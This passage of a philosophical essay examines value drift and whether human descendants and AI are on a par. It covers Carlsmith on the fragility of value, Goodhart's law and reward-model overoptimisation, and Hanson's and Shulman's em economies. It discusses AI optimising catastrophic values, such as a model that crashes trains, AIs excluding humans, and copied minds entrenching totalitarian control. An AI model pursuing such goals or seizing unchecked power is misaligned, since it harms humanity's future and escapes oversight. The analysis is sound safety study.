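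The objection works only if the same descendants are both as alien to us as the AI and too dear to us to condemn. It can therefore seem stronger than it is if we think of near descendants when asking whether we could condemn them, and of remote ones when asking whether they are as alien as the AI.

There may be such a group. Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, replies to Cowie that the strategy can work if moral reasons and reasons for belief are instances of fundamentally the same relation. Hanson could say something similar about lineage. Parents often go on loving a child whose values they detest, so at least some of our loyalty does not depend on resemblance. If that loyalty is to whatever carries on our line, and AIs carry it on too, then our descendants can be dear to us even if they are alien, and the parity holds. This does not show that many people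 feel such a loyalty towards creatures with nothing human left in them.

### What a successful charge needs

A charge of proving too much refutes an argument when it meets three conditions:

- The premises that produce the unwelcome result are the ones the argument actually relies on.
- The result is implausible on independent grounds, so that people who found the argument convincing would also reject the result.
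- No principled restriction allows the original conclusion while blocking the unwelcome one. A restriction is principled if there is a reason for it besides escaping the objection.

The middle condition is a matter of degree. Cowie's survey *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* notes that error theorists may give up facts about beauty, or about what is good for a person, without feeling that this weakens their view. If they gave up reasons for belief, they might have to give up the sciences too. Even that may not change everyone's mind. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) concludes that the parity argument does little to persuade people who already disbelieve in reasons that apply to us regardless of what we want.

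The descendants objection is weak against people who already accept its conclusion. Nesov had decided that human value drift would lose the future before anyone raised this as an objection, so it gave him no reason to change his view. The objection is much more effective against people who have never worried about their great-grandchildren's values, provided that they fear AI because its values would be far from their own and not mainly because it might kill them.

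The any-successor objection does not have this problem, since nearly everyone would reject some successors. Its weakness is that few of the people it targets hold Boundless Acceptance.

The charge of proving too much works against the defence that drift is harmless because each generation changes its values only a little. Enough small steps could lead from our values to those of paperclippers, so the defence would imply that this change is harmless too. The same reasoning would show that punching people is harmless, since a very light touch is harmless and an extra thousandth of a newton never makes a harmless touch harmful. We can be sure that this conclusion is wrong without knowing where the reasoning fails.

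A restriction can defeat either objection, but naming a difference is not enough to make the restriction principled. Hallvard Lillehammer points out in his encyclopedia entry *Companions in Guilt Strategy* that any two things are alike in some respects and different in others. The similarity must be the one on which the issue depends, and other differences must not outweigh it. In *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory*, Rowland makes the right kind of restriction by developing an error theory only about second-personal reasons, roughly those that arise from people's standing to make demands on one another. Reasons for belief do not come from anyone's demands, so this narrower theory does not apply to them. In the dispute about drift, an AI's starting point outside the human range may justify a restriction of this kind, but being made of silicon does not.

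### Three credences

People can agree about the logic of the descendants objection and still draw opposite conclusions from it, as a calculation shows. Suppose someone who has not noticed the contradiction assigns credences (degrees of confidence between 0 and 1) of 0.7 to Alarm, 0.6 to Parity and 0.8 to Acceptance, and treats the three as independent. Their credence that all three are true is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336.

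The objection rules that combination out, leaving possibilities with a total probability of 0.664. Alarm is true in 0.7 − 0.336 = 0.364 of the original total, so its new credence is 0.364 ÷ 0.664, or about 0.55. By the same method, Parity falls to about 0.40 and Acceptance to about 0.70. This person should now think Parity is probably false and Alarm is only slightly more likely to be true than false.

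The other rows of the table each change one starting credence.

| Start: Alarm, Parity, Acceptance | Alarm after | Parity after | Acceptance after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.70, **0.95**, 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| **0.95**, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 0.70, 0.60, **0.30** | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

People who start with different beliefs can reach different conclusions here without making a logical mistake. Someone who begins nearly certain of Parity ends up doubting Alarm, as Hanson does, while someone nearly certain of Alarm ends up rejecting Parity, as Mowshowitz does. A person who always doubted that human drift was acceptable hardly changes their mind about AI and becomes more worried about people, which is close to Nesov's view.

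A shorter calculation multiplies each claim's odds (the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false) by the chance that the other two are not both true. For Parity in the first row, the odds fall from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 1.5 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.66, a credence of 0.40. The claim with the lowest initial credence always loses the largest share of its odds, so Hanson's use of the objection works best on people who were already less sure of Alarm than of the other two claims.

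The assumption of independence simplifies the arithmetic but is doubtful, because people who fear AI also tend to deny that it resembles our descendants. They would start with a credence below 0.336 in the impossible combination and so would have less to revise. At most two of the three claims can be true, so anyone whose credences in them add up to more than 2 has to revise. The first person's add up to 2.1, so at least one has to fall. Someone with credences of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.75, which add up to 1.95, may already have allowed for the contradiction, in which case the objection would give them no new reason to change their mind.

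### Can both objections succeed?

Both objections can show that certain claims are inconsistent with each other, but this doesn't refute parity. Someone could accept that human values will drift as far as AI values and that only the distance matters, yet reject both Alarm and Boundless Acceptance. They would think that some values would ruin the future whoever held them, but that neither people nor AIs will end up with those values. Someone else could accept the same two claims and expect both people and AIs to end up with ruinous values. Parity requires us to judge equal changes equally, but it doesn't settle whether to judge them kindly or harshly.

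Condemning our descendants and welcoming paperclippers are both absurd, but this refutes the parity behind both conclusions only if we also assume that the AIs we actually get will be something like paperclippers. Without that premise, we can approve of our descendants, reject paperclippers and keep parity, because AIs don't have to be paperclippers.

The further premise that human values will drift as far as AI values counts heavily against parity. Suppose someone gives Alarm and Acceptance a probability of 0.9 each and Parity 0.6, again independently. Ruling out that all three are true lowers the probability of Parity to about 0.22. But this person can still either deny the premise, as Mowshowitz does, or accept it and say that something besides distance matters, as Grace's concern for experience suggests.

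That choice creates a difficulty for anyone who uses the descendants objection to calm fears of AI. Critics may ask whether such a person would also welcome paperclippers. The person can reply by denying Full Parity and requiring, for example, that successors be conscious as well as not too distant in their values. This reply is consistent with the descendants objection, which needs only the claim about distance. But anyone who gives it concedes that an AI could be worse than our descendants even if its values were no further from ours than theirs are, and people who fear AI can then base their alarm on that difference.

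## Does the argument about misaligned AI also condemn other people?

The descendants objection usually relies on a forecast that human values will drift very far. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith raises a version that needs no forecast because it concerns people alive now. If a powerful AI would ruin the future because its values differ slightly from ours, then a powerful human whose values differ slightly from ours, even a friend, might ruin it too. Because this version doesn't involve descendants, it can't be criticized for switching between near and remote ones.

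The title builds on Carlsmith's earlier essay about "deep atheism", which *Notes on deep atheism* (Nielsen, 2025) describes as a fundamental distrust of the universe. Carlsmith's main example of a deep atheist is Yudkowsky, who doesn't trust nature or AIs to produce anything good by default. Yudkowsky still has some trust in human hearts, while the even deeper atheist has lost that trust too.

### One missing value

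Yudkowsky gave the classic statement of the fragility of value in *Value is Fragile*, an essay from 2009. He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in reliable detail. He did not want the future to look familiar. If things went well, he expected strange beings with pleasures we could not begin to share, and he was glad of it. But he thought an agent with nearly all our values could miss that future by lacking just one, and he gave three examples:

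- A mind lacks boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind wants the feelings that humans enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and has done neither.
- A mind values everything except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, and there is nobody to enjoy them.

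He was unsure whether the third mind was possible. He expected readers to object that every intelligent mind needs boredom, because a mind that never tried anything new would learn nothing. He answered that most minds would explore only as long as exploring was useful, and would then repeat the best thing they had found. This is a fair reply to Hanson's suggestion that AIs will need something like play, although exploring might stay useful for a very long time in a world full of competitors.

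Yudkowsky thought the future could lack some human values and still keep most of its worth. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. He added that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few. Human values could therefore drift a long way. People could change their art, religion and family life beyond recognition and still have all three qualities, though great-grandchildren who brought back slavery would have lost much of their sympathy.

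Yudkowsky was stricter elsewhere. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if you took an exact, thousand-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value created by an AI following it would fall off rapidly. Grace objected that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of small difference. She wrote that one could also call human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong, yet programs that learn to draw faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Her comparison is less reassuring about AIs that maximise what people value than about AIs that imitate it, since a program searching for the image with the highest possible score for "face" might produce something that nobody would recognise as a face.

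### Friends with ruinous values

Carlsmith noticed that some of his friends hold the values that are supposed to ruin the future. They would not mind repeating the best experience forever, or would be content for people to live in experience machines, which supply any experience you like without contact with reality. He also knows a few people who see a much weaker connection between consciousness and moral importance than Yudkowsky does. If these friends would keep their views on reflection, they are paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky.

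One can reply that the friends' future would not be worthless. Someone who finds a universe of repetitive bliss a terrible waste may still much prefer it to a universe of paperclips. But then a mind can lack one of Yudkowsky's essential values and still create a future worth having, so value is less fragile than he claimed.

Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Scott Alexander to explain how people who get on well could want very different futures. Several train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area share a track for a while, so along that stretch it doesn't matter which train you board, but the lines then split and end at opposite sides of the map. Moral systems similarly agree about theft and charity because people designed them to fit the same familiar cases, but they diverge when taken to extremes. One system fills the universe with rats on heroin, while another has us sing praises forever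 inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Classical and negative utilitarians may read the same blogs, but they too would diverge if they had unlimited power. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about minimizing suffering, would empty it.

The same argument applies among classical utilitarians. They might disagree about exactly which pleasure is best, and each faction would then see the others' preferred pleasure as a mutated version of happiness. Anyone who took the argument seriously enough would trust nobody with the future except their present self, who exists only for a moment. They could not trust their own later selves, because a documentary, a love affair or indigestion might slightly change their values for no good reason.

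Carlsmith does not hold this view and says that Yudkowsky does not either. He thinks that some of the abstract premises behind alarm about AI lead towards it, and that people who accept those premises need something further to avoid it. The regress shows that a slight difference in values is not a sufficient reason for alarm, unless we are also prepared to be alarmed about almost everyone we know. It gives no reason to think that misaligned AIs are safe. An argument does not prove too much if there is a principled way to restrict it, so we need to know when slight differences matter.

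### When slightly different goals come apart

The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has seen is extremal Goodhart, a form of Goodhart's law. The law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes the extremal form from a milder one, regressional Goodhart, in which the measure is merely imperfect. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will miss some good players. In extremal Goodhart, optimising hard for the measure leads to cases outside the range where it worked at all.

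Applied to values, the argument is that two goals can agree in the ordinary cases we have experienced, but may be unrelated across the far larger range of possible futures that a very powerful agent searches. The future that is best by the agent's goal would then be no better by ours, on average, than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith points out that the argument is incomplete until someone explains when and why the two goals stop agreeing.

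Suppose you must choose one of a million options, and you can see only a proxy score that has a correlation of 0.9 with true value. True value and the errors in the proxy are independent and follow normal (bell-curve) distributions. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected maximum of *n* normal draws as about (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean. For a million options, the highest proxy score is therefore about 4.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the true value of that option is on average 0.9 × 4.87 = 4.38 standard deviations above the mean.

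So optimising for the slightly wrong goal achieves nine-tenths of the possible gain. With a trillion options, the proportion would be the same and the gain would be larger. Under these assumptions, value is not fragile, however hard anyone optimises.

Suppose the correlation is still 0.9 but the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. With Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example, the largest of a million errors is typically about thirty times the standard deviation of true value. No option's true value can match that, so the chosen option is the one with the largest positive error. The table gives the average true value of the chosen option, in standard deviations above the mean.

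| How you choose | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best of a million by true value | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Best of a million by proxy | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Random pick from the top 1 per cent by proxy | 2.4 | 2.1 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result, modelling optimisation as requiring a higher and higher proxy score. If the errors are independent of true value and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the expected true value of an option that meets the requirement eventually returns to the average for all options, as if nobody had optimised. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit.

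We therefore learn little from a high correlation alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, warn that with thick-tailed errors it may be counterproductive to narrow the choice beyond about the top half of options when the correlation is 0.9, or beyond the top 14 per cent when it is 0.99. Those limits are much too cautious for the example in the table, where a pick from the top 1 per cent does well, but such a narrow pick does worse under some other distributions.

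In the dispute about values, the "error" is the difference between how two agents value the same future. A heavy tail means that they agree closely about nearly everything, but one of them sees enormous value in a few possibilities that the other cares little about. Carlsmith's friends and their experience machines may be an example. Nobody has measured the tail of these differences between two people, or between a person and an AI, so we cannot tell from the mathematics whether either pair's values would diverge.

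### Disagreement about the best future

The errors are also unlikely to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the proxy is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value. Even so, the highest scores come almost entirely from middling options, so the top-scoring option is never much better than average, however long the search. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a worse case, in which the largest errors tend to occur in the options with the lowest true value. Hard optimisation then drives true value to its minimum. They also found that dependence does no such damage when the goal and the errors are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the errors.

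These cases are closer to extremal Goodhart, because the proxy goes wrong in particular places and the search finds them. Something similar happens in AI training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers optimised answers against a learned reward model, and their scores on a second model, which stood in for true quality, eventually got worse. The paper attributes this mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a point. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, so they suspect that dependence, rather than heavy tails, explains the decline.

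Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how closely an AI's values must match ours for us to rule out disaster. They call the AI's values catastrophic if unlimited optimisation for them would push the expected value of the world, by our standards, to its lowest possible level. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and training guarantees that the AI disagrees with us about no more than a set share of them. If we regard no state as perfect and the guarantee allows disagreement about even one state, the AI's values can still be catastrophic.

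In one model, a railway junction has two trains and four possible switch settings. The AI and its makers assign the same values to three of the settings: 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth setting makes the trains crash. The makers value it at 0 and the AI values it at 1, so the AI crashes the trains. In a second model, with a continuous range of states, however strict the test of agreement is, some catastrophic values pass it as long as it allows any disagreement.

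These theorems show that training could produce catastrophic values, but inferring that it probably will requires a further argument about how training works. The theorems also do not depend on the agent being a machine. Suppose two people agreed about everything except one possible future, which the first ranked best and the second ranked worst. The first person's values would be catastrophic by the second's standards.

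But the railway example also suggests a reason for hope. If the AI had disagreed with its makers only about whether the second-best setting was worth 0.7 or 0.6, it would still have chosen the best one. An agent that optimises without limit acts only on what it ranks highest, so the number of disagreements matters much less than whether they change its top choice. People can therefore safely trust one another with the future without sharing all their values, as long as each person's idea of the best future is one the others would find good. A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian fail this test, but it is much easier to pass than a test of exact agreement.

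### Whether people would converge on reflection

One way to stop the regress is to claim that most people would come to want similar things if they thought for long enough. Yudkowsky and the friends with experience machines might then agree about boredom and contact with reality. Carlsmith thinks this claim may be true, but he also thinks nobody has defended it properly, and he is suspicious of how convenient it is. People share bodies, genes, ways of thinking and much of their upbringing to a greater extent than an AI does, but someone still has to show that this is enough to make them want similar things.

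The standard explanation of why AIs would not converge with us makes this harder. Yudkowsky says that reality corrects false beliefs, because predictions based on them fail, but nothing comparable corrects a goal. Soares expects the first powerful AI minds to be a tangle of poorly connected parts, whose final goals depend on the details of how they resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith observes that this also describes human minds well. If reflection can lead such an AI to almost any goals, we need to know what keeps it from doing the same to people.

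A reasonable answer is that humans have similar starting points, which would make them more likely to converge with each other than with AIs. But this answer is weaker the less similar people are. It applies better to two people alive today than to one of them and a descendant who has redesigned their own emotions, so it does little to defend the distant descendants Hanson has in mind. It would also apply to AIs that learn from human writing, if they start near us.

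Selfishness is another obstacle. If Bob and Sally each want pleasure and status for themselves, they would disagree about the best future even if they meant the same thing by happiness. One might hope that such wants have a limit, and that people would turn to more generous aims once they had all they could use. Carlsmith asks whether we could then give AIs wants with a limit too.

Many people also want other people's wishes to be fulfilled. If Sally ruled the world and cared about Bob's wishes, Bob could do well even if she found his pleasures absurd. She would need only a reliable concern for his values, not a detailed copy of them. This weakens the regress between people without requiring their values to converge. It would also weaken the regress between people and AIs if developers could build that concern into AIs, but a single mistake about whose wishes count, or about what a wish is,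 could bring back the original problem.

People who fear AI are often impatient with this question. In Carlsmith's description, they have just warned that everyone is about to be killed, and someone has started to quarrel about which humans should win. He agrees that people should sometimes put such differences aside. This is a good reason to deal with extinction first, but it leaves open which values would make the survivors' future good.

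### Unchecked power

In the regress, we imagine each person as a superintelligent dictator who turns their values into a consistent formula and rearranges every reachable galaxy to maximise it. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would produce something far better than paperclips even then. But he thinks we should be wary of judging anyone by this standard, whether human or AI. We have never all shared the same values, and much of our peace depends on not having to find out what our neighbours would do with unlimited power. Laws, elections, rival institutions and the ability to fight back help prevent anyone from gaining that power.

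This makes the objection's conclusion much less absurd. It would be outrageous to tell a friend that their values are as bad as a paperclipper's, but not to say that you wouldn't want them, or anyone, to have sole and permanent control of the universe. We can still be alarmed about any agent that escapes every check on its power, and this would apply equally to a person who used an obedient AI to take over the world.

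It would also apply to human drift much less often. Our great-grandchildren may have strange values, but if they share power and improvise as people always have, they will not push any one set of values to its extreme. In the heavy-tailed example, a random pick from the top 1 per cent of options by the proxy was worth about twenty times as much as the top-scoring option. Cross and colleagues similarly recommend AI designs that limit how hard a system optimises. One such design, the quantilizer, picks from a top fraction of its options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Slightly wrong values do much less harm in an agent that settles for a good enough option. However, competition may prevent anyone from settling for that, and if Bostrom is right, it could push even a world without a dictator to an extreme that nobody chose.

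Carlsmith argues that our safety depends on what AIs value, and disagrees with people who conclude that we will be safe as long as there are many AIs with different values and none of them takes over. If one AI wants staples, another wants thumbtacks, and neither cares about us, their fighting and trading may produce something more interesting than a universe of paperclips, though perhaps not by much, and we might be dead. Yudkowsky expects such AIs to bargain with one another and leave us out, because we would be too weak to threaten them and would have nothing they wanted. In that case, a balance of power among the AIs would not protect us. Carlsmith concludes that those with good values need enough power to defend themselves, but do not need to rule.

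How much strength a person needs depends on what they want. Someone who wants a long and happy life among friends could have nearly all of it with a tiny part of one solar system, if nobody could take it away. Someone who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, and who controls a billionth of its resources, will achieve about a billionth of what they hoped for if everyone else's projects are worthless to them. Sharing power therefore eases the first person's fear much more than the second's.

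### Whether population growth would be bad for us

This essay prompted the reader's argument from population growth that powerful newcomers need not make us worse off. The reader agreed with Carlsmith that we should expect poor treatment if every powerful agent is indifferent to us. But if humans are paperclippers to one another and every such newcomer harms us, the reader argued, each birth is bad news for everyone already alive.

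The reader then applied the same reasoning to AI. The reader doubted that 8 billion humans would be worse off in a world of 80 billion agents with human-level ability, nine-tenths of them AIs. It also did not seem worse to live alongside 8 billion AIs that were slightly smarter than we are and on average nine times as powerful. In either world, humans would have about a tenth of the power.

Population growth is a good counterexample to measuring people's prospects by their share of power. When the population grows tenfold, an average person's share falls to a tenth of what it was. But if the newcomers' work and inventions make the economy more than ten times as large, that person still ends up richer. This is roughly what has happened in human history, and AIs that invent and trade could have the same effect.

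The newcomers' values could still do harm in the long run. An economy can grow, but the number of galaxies we can ever reach does not grow with it. If each group eventually uses its share of them for things that are worthless to the others, a smaller share is a real loss, even though it doesn't show up in today's rising incomes. The reader was asking what is good for people now, while Yudkowsky was asking what the universe will finally contain, so population growth could be good for all of us even if value is fragile.

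Past population growth was also safe for reasons that may not apply to AI. Each newcomer arrived as a baby, depended on other people for years, and grew up about as strong as everyone else. Most came to care at least a little about others, and those who didn't care still needed other people's work. The reader's exception for AIs that are hostile or stand apart from us allows for this. An AI nine times as powerful as a person might be a good neighbour while it needed human customers and obeyed the same courts, but it might stop being one if it no longer needed the customers or the courts, even if its values stayed the same.

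## Emulation economies as a test of the parity

An em can be powerful, but it starts with the values of the person whose brain it copies, because it has that person's memories, habits and affections. This makes ems a good test of the parity claim. People who deny parity rely mostly on the starting point. They argue that human values start within a small region, while an AI's could start anywhere. If a world of ems came to have values that we found repellent, the cause would have to be something that happened after they were created, such as further copying or competition, and it might happen to biological descendants and AIs as well.

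Hanson outlined such a world in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and described it in detail in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers learn to scan a brain and model its cells before anyone knows how to write a mind from scratch. They can then move a mind to a computer much as programmers move software to a new machine, without understanding how all of it works. They can copy the mind, run it faster or slower and make some useful tweaks, but they cannot redesign it, so the emulated minds, or ems, stay recognisably human.

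### From cheap copies to low wages

Hanson explains the economics with the example of a contract lawyer who has become an em. She doesn't mind whether the world contains more people like her. An investor offers to lend the money for a copy, which will have her skills and memories but not her savings, spouse or job. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living. Copies are worth making as long as lawyers earn more than that minimum, so they multiply until the wage falls to it. Only a few ems need to reason this way for this to happen. The total number of lawyers rises, but other lawyers lose their jobs to the new ones, many of whom are copies of the same woman.

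Unlike a child, a copy can start work immediately. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware once about a thousand people have become ems and compete for jobs, and engineers have found about a thousand useful tweaks.

Employers would copy whoever did the job best. Hanson expects most ems to come from about a thousand humans, as able and driven as Olympic medallists or heads of state. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he thinks these few would supply all the variety of values and abilities that the economy needs. He calls all the copies of one person a clan. Members would trust their clan more than we trust our families, and the law would hold the clan responsible for what its members do.

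The book's opening chapters describe how ems live. Most work in virtual-reality offices. Their virtual world is beautiful and free from hunger, illness and pain, but their wages barely cover the cost of existing, so they work at least half their waking hours. A typical em thinks a thousand times faster than a human, and a robot body that felt natural to it would be two millimetres tall. The economy doubles about every month. At any moment most ems are temporary copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a much slower speed. They see ending less as death than as a choice not to remember those hours, an attitude Hanson predicted in 1994. Biological humans can't earn wages, but most live comfortably on their investments, far from the em cities. The era may last only a year or two, which seems like millennia to ems, before something stranger follows.

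Ems' values would differ from ours too. Hanson thinks wealth has let us drift back towards the values of foragers. Ems are poor, so he expects them to value order, hierarchy, religion and work more than we do, and to value leisure, travel and variety less. Their society is less democratic than ours, and they have less contact with children.

Much of this change could happen without anyone changing their mind. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the dominant values would soon be those of the few initial uploads with the most extreme values, who would work for the lowest wages. Every em could keep the values it had as a human, and endorse them on reflection, while the values of the population changed almost completely. Individual reflection therefore does not protect against value drift if something else determines which individuals multiply.

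### How fast selection can work

Suppose that ems come in two types, which differ only in how much they care about leisure. The keener workers start as 1 per cent of the population and leave 5 per cent more copies than the others in each copying cycle. The ratio of keener workers to others therefore starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 5 per cent each cycle. They make up 99 per cent of the population once the ratio reaches 99 to 1, which is 99 × 99 = 9,801 times its starting value. This takes ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 190 cycles.

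If a cycle takes a month, the change takes just under 16 years, and the keen workers become a majority in less than eight. With the same advantage but human generations of 25 years, the same change would take about as long as the time since the Egyptians built the pyramids.

| Advantage per cycle | Cycles from 1 to 99 per cent | With monthly cycles | With 25-year generations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
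| 1 per cent | 924 | 77 years | 23,000 years |
| 5 per cent | 188 | 16 years | 4,700 years |
| 20 per cent | 50 | 4 years | 1,300 years |

Hanson thought in 1994 that the world was changing too fast for natural selection among humans to keep up, and that copying emulated minds would let selection catch up. Copies also inherit values much more reliably than children do.

But on Hanson's own timetable, this kind of selection has little time to work. In two years of monthly cycles, a 5 per cent advantage raises the keen workers' share from 1 per cent to only about 3 per cent. The advantage would have to be much bigger, or the cycles much shorter, to make a large difference within the era he describes.

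Most of the change would have to come at the start, when someone decides whom to scan and copy. Hanson expected investors to look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because such people would be the most likely to repay their loans. Picking one person in eight million selects far more strongly than a 5 per cent advantage over a few dozen cycles. That choice is also easier to influence, because identifiable people make it.

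### Whether ems would stay human

Hanson's colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, thought this choice would remove most of what made ems human. In a post on Econlib (2016), he asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who had hardly any personal life and would serve them without complaint. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he concluded that ems would differ only modestly from other AIs, and that it was silly to talk about their love lives.

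Caplan thus reaches a kind of parity by arguing that ems will be less like us than Hanson hopes, whereas Hanson usually reaches it by arguing that AIs will be more like us than we fear.

Scott Alexander made a similar criticism in a mostly admiring review, which Hanson quotes in his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*. Alexander imagined an economy that replaced its workers with robots, then its investors with algorithms, and finally its customers with other companies, until it ran without anyone. He thought an em economy would be an early stage of the same process, in which employers would suppress ems' sexual desire and use the equivalent of stimulant drugs to keep them focused on work. He saw "almost no interesting difference" between the economy without people and an em world that made full use of such tweaks.

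Hanson answered that Alexander underrated how useful ordinary human traits are. Workers who take breaks get more done. People whose minds wander notice problems and opportunities that focused people miss, and those who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. Love and sex can help sustain those relationships. He also pointed out that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding job as a psychiatrist, was the sort of person an em economy would copy, "pretty much just as he is".

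This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a life devoted to work is worthless. It is less convincing as a forecast, because a trait can be useful in today's workers only because nobody can yet separate it from the rest of the mind. A commenter on Hanson's reply argued that a company needs to improve only one em to take over an industry. If a modified em did the same work with 10 per cent less computing, employers would switch to copies of it. Its designers could live off the licence fees, so many people would do such research. Hanson thinks the brain's complexity would limit what they could change, at least during the early em era, but he gave no assurances about the long term. That era might last only a year or two, so the long term could begin soon after the first ems.

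In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, Hanson said that ems would be poor but live in surroundings we would consider luxurious. A participant replied that ems who noticed the luxury would lose out to ems who ignored it and gave the job all their attention. Hanson answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. That is true, but it shows only that competition would permit the luxury, and the participant was asking whether anyone would still enjoy it.

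### Copies that never drift

In the selection example, no em changes its values. Real ems' values would change as they gained experience. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman explained how to prevent this.

An employer or a government saves an em in a particular state of mind. It makes copies and checks their loyalties through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of their software. If the copies pass, it can use any number of them as workers, soldiers or police. It deletes each copy after a short time, before experience has had time to change the copy's values, and starts a fresh one from the saved state.

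The method works best with ems who accept deletion. Shulman thinks suitable people already exist. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Other people might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as soldiers accept death. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related ems who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

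He expects superorganisms to compete well. They could save the state of a worker who was rested and absorbed in the job, then run a new copy for every short task, which might multiply output severalfold. They could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let them outbid ems who wanted to go on living.

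Superorganisms would also be dangerous enemies. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would destroy a rival completely, but lead to retaliation that would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Ordinary people would have an excellent reason not to attack, but a superorganism could regard the losses as no worse than everyday deletion and replace its dead using hardware captured in the war.

Shulman's method weakens one of the better arguments against parity, which is that people can choose a machine's goals before switching it on, while only a tyranny could fix the goals of free human beings. Ems have human minds, yet whoever controlled their saved states could fix their goals. So how easily a mind's values can be controlled depends less on whether it is human than on whether somebody can copy and reset it. Shulman notes that copies who never change could enforce a liberal constitution or "an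 appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

Even perfect resetting would not stop the population's values from changing, because one kind of superorganism could still outgrow another. Shulman feared that competition would also push superorganisms into risky experiments on their own software, and that their members might eventually become worthless by the standards of earlier generations. He thought they could avoid this by forming a singleton. Each superorganism would contribute copies to joint inspection teams that watched everyone for breaches of the agreement. Regular resets would stop the inspectors from using what they had learned to plan an attack.

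Ems would therefore make endless competition less likely and a singleton with bad values more likely. Shulman advised selecting, testing and cultivating the first ems carefully, before competition had changed them much.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution and business both produce close agreement on values in small groups, such as a team or a firm, and much less in nations. He thought it might be hard to keep the values of a large system uniform while its parts adapted to different tasks. If every worker were copied from a single template, a firm would lose what its specialists had learned, since there might be no easy way to merge their minds. He added that evolution has already made people loyal team members, so making them more loyal might make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

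He also thought superorganisms were mostly unnecessary, because property, contracts and trade could secure most of the same gains, and he did not think coordinating through shared values was free of drawbacks. For example, an em could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

Hanson and Shulman differ mainly on scale. Hanson granted in his reply that copies of one highly trained em would find it easier to coordinate, and his later book relies heavily on temporary copies and loyal clans. But he expected many clans to keep competing under law, and saw no reason for them to merge into anything that ruled the world. His point about learning is a serious problem for Shulman. A worker who is reset to the same state every day gains no experience, so preventing drift this way also prevents some of the change we call growing wiser.

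### Ems as a safer route to AI

If ems start with human values, it might be wise to create them before other kinds of AI. A contributor to LessWrong recommended this as a hedge in case designing a safe AI from scratch proved too hard. The contributor compared a world where people build an AI that their best scientists believe is friendly, and connect it to the internet, with one where they upload a thousand of their best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businesspeople. If a few of the uploads turned out to be sociopaths, the contributor argued, the others could probably stop them, whereas a mistake about the AI might kill everyone. The contributor admitted one disadvantage of uploading, which is that a cruel human with great power might enjoy torture, while an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would have no interest in it.

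Vladimir Nesov replied that the advantage would last only until someone improved the uploads. Making them much cleverer would mean altering brains that nobody understood, and nobody could hold their values constant without a theory of what human values are. The uploads would therefore have to stay much as they were or let their values drift. He added that the drift would not correct itself, because an upload whose values had shifted would prefer the new ones and have no reason to restore the old ones. The next shift would then start from the new values.

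Someone in the discussion answered that human preferences have always changed and that hardly anyone thinks this was bad. Nesov's argument showed that uploads could go wrong, but not how likely that was, and a complete theory of human values might arrive too late to be useful. Nesov accepted that uploads could help as faster researchers if somebody managed them closely, but he doubted that anyone could keep control of the technology once it spread.

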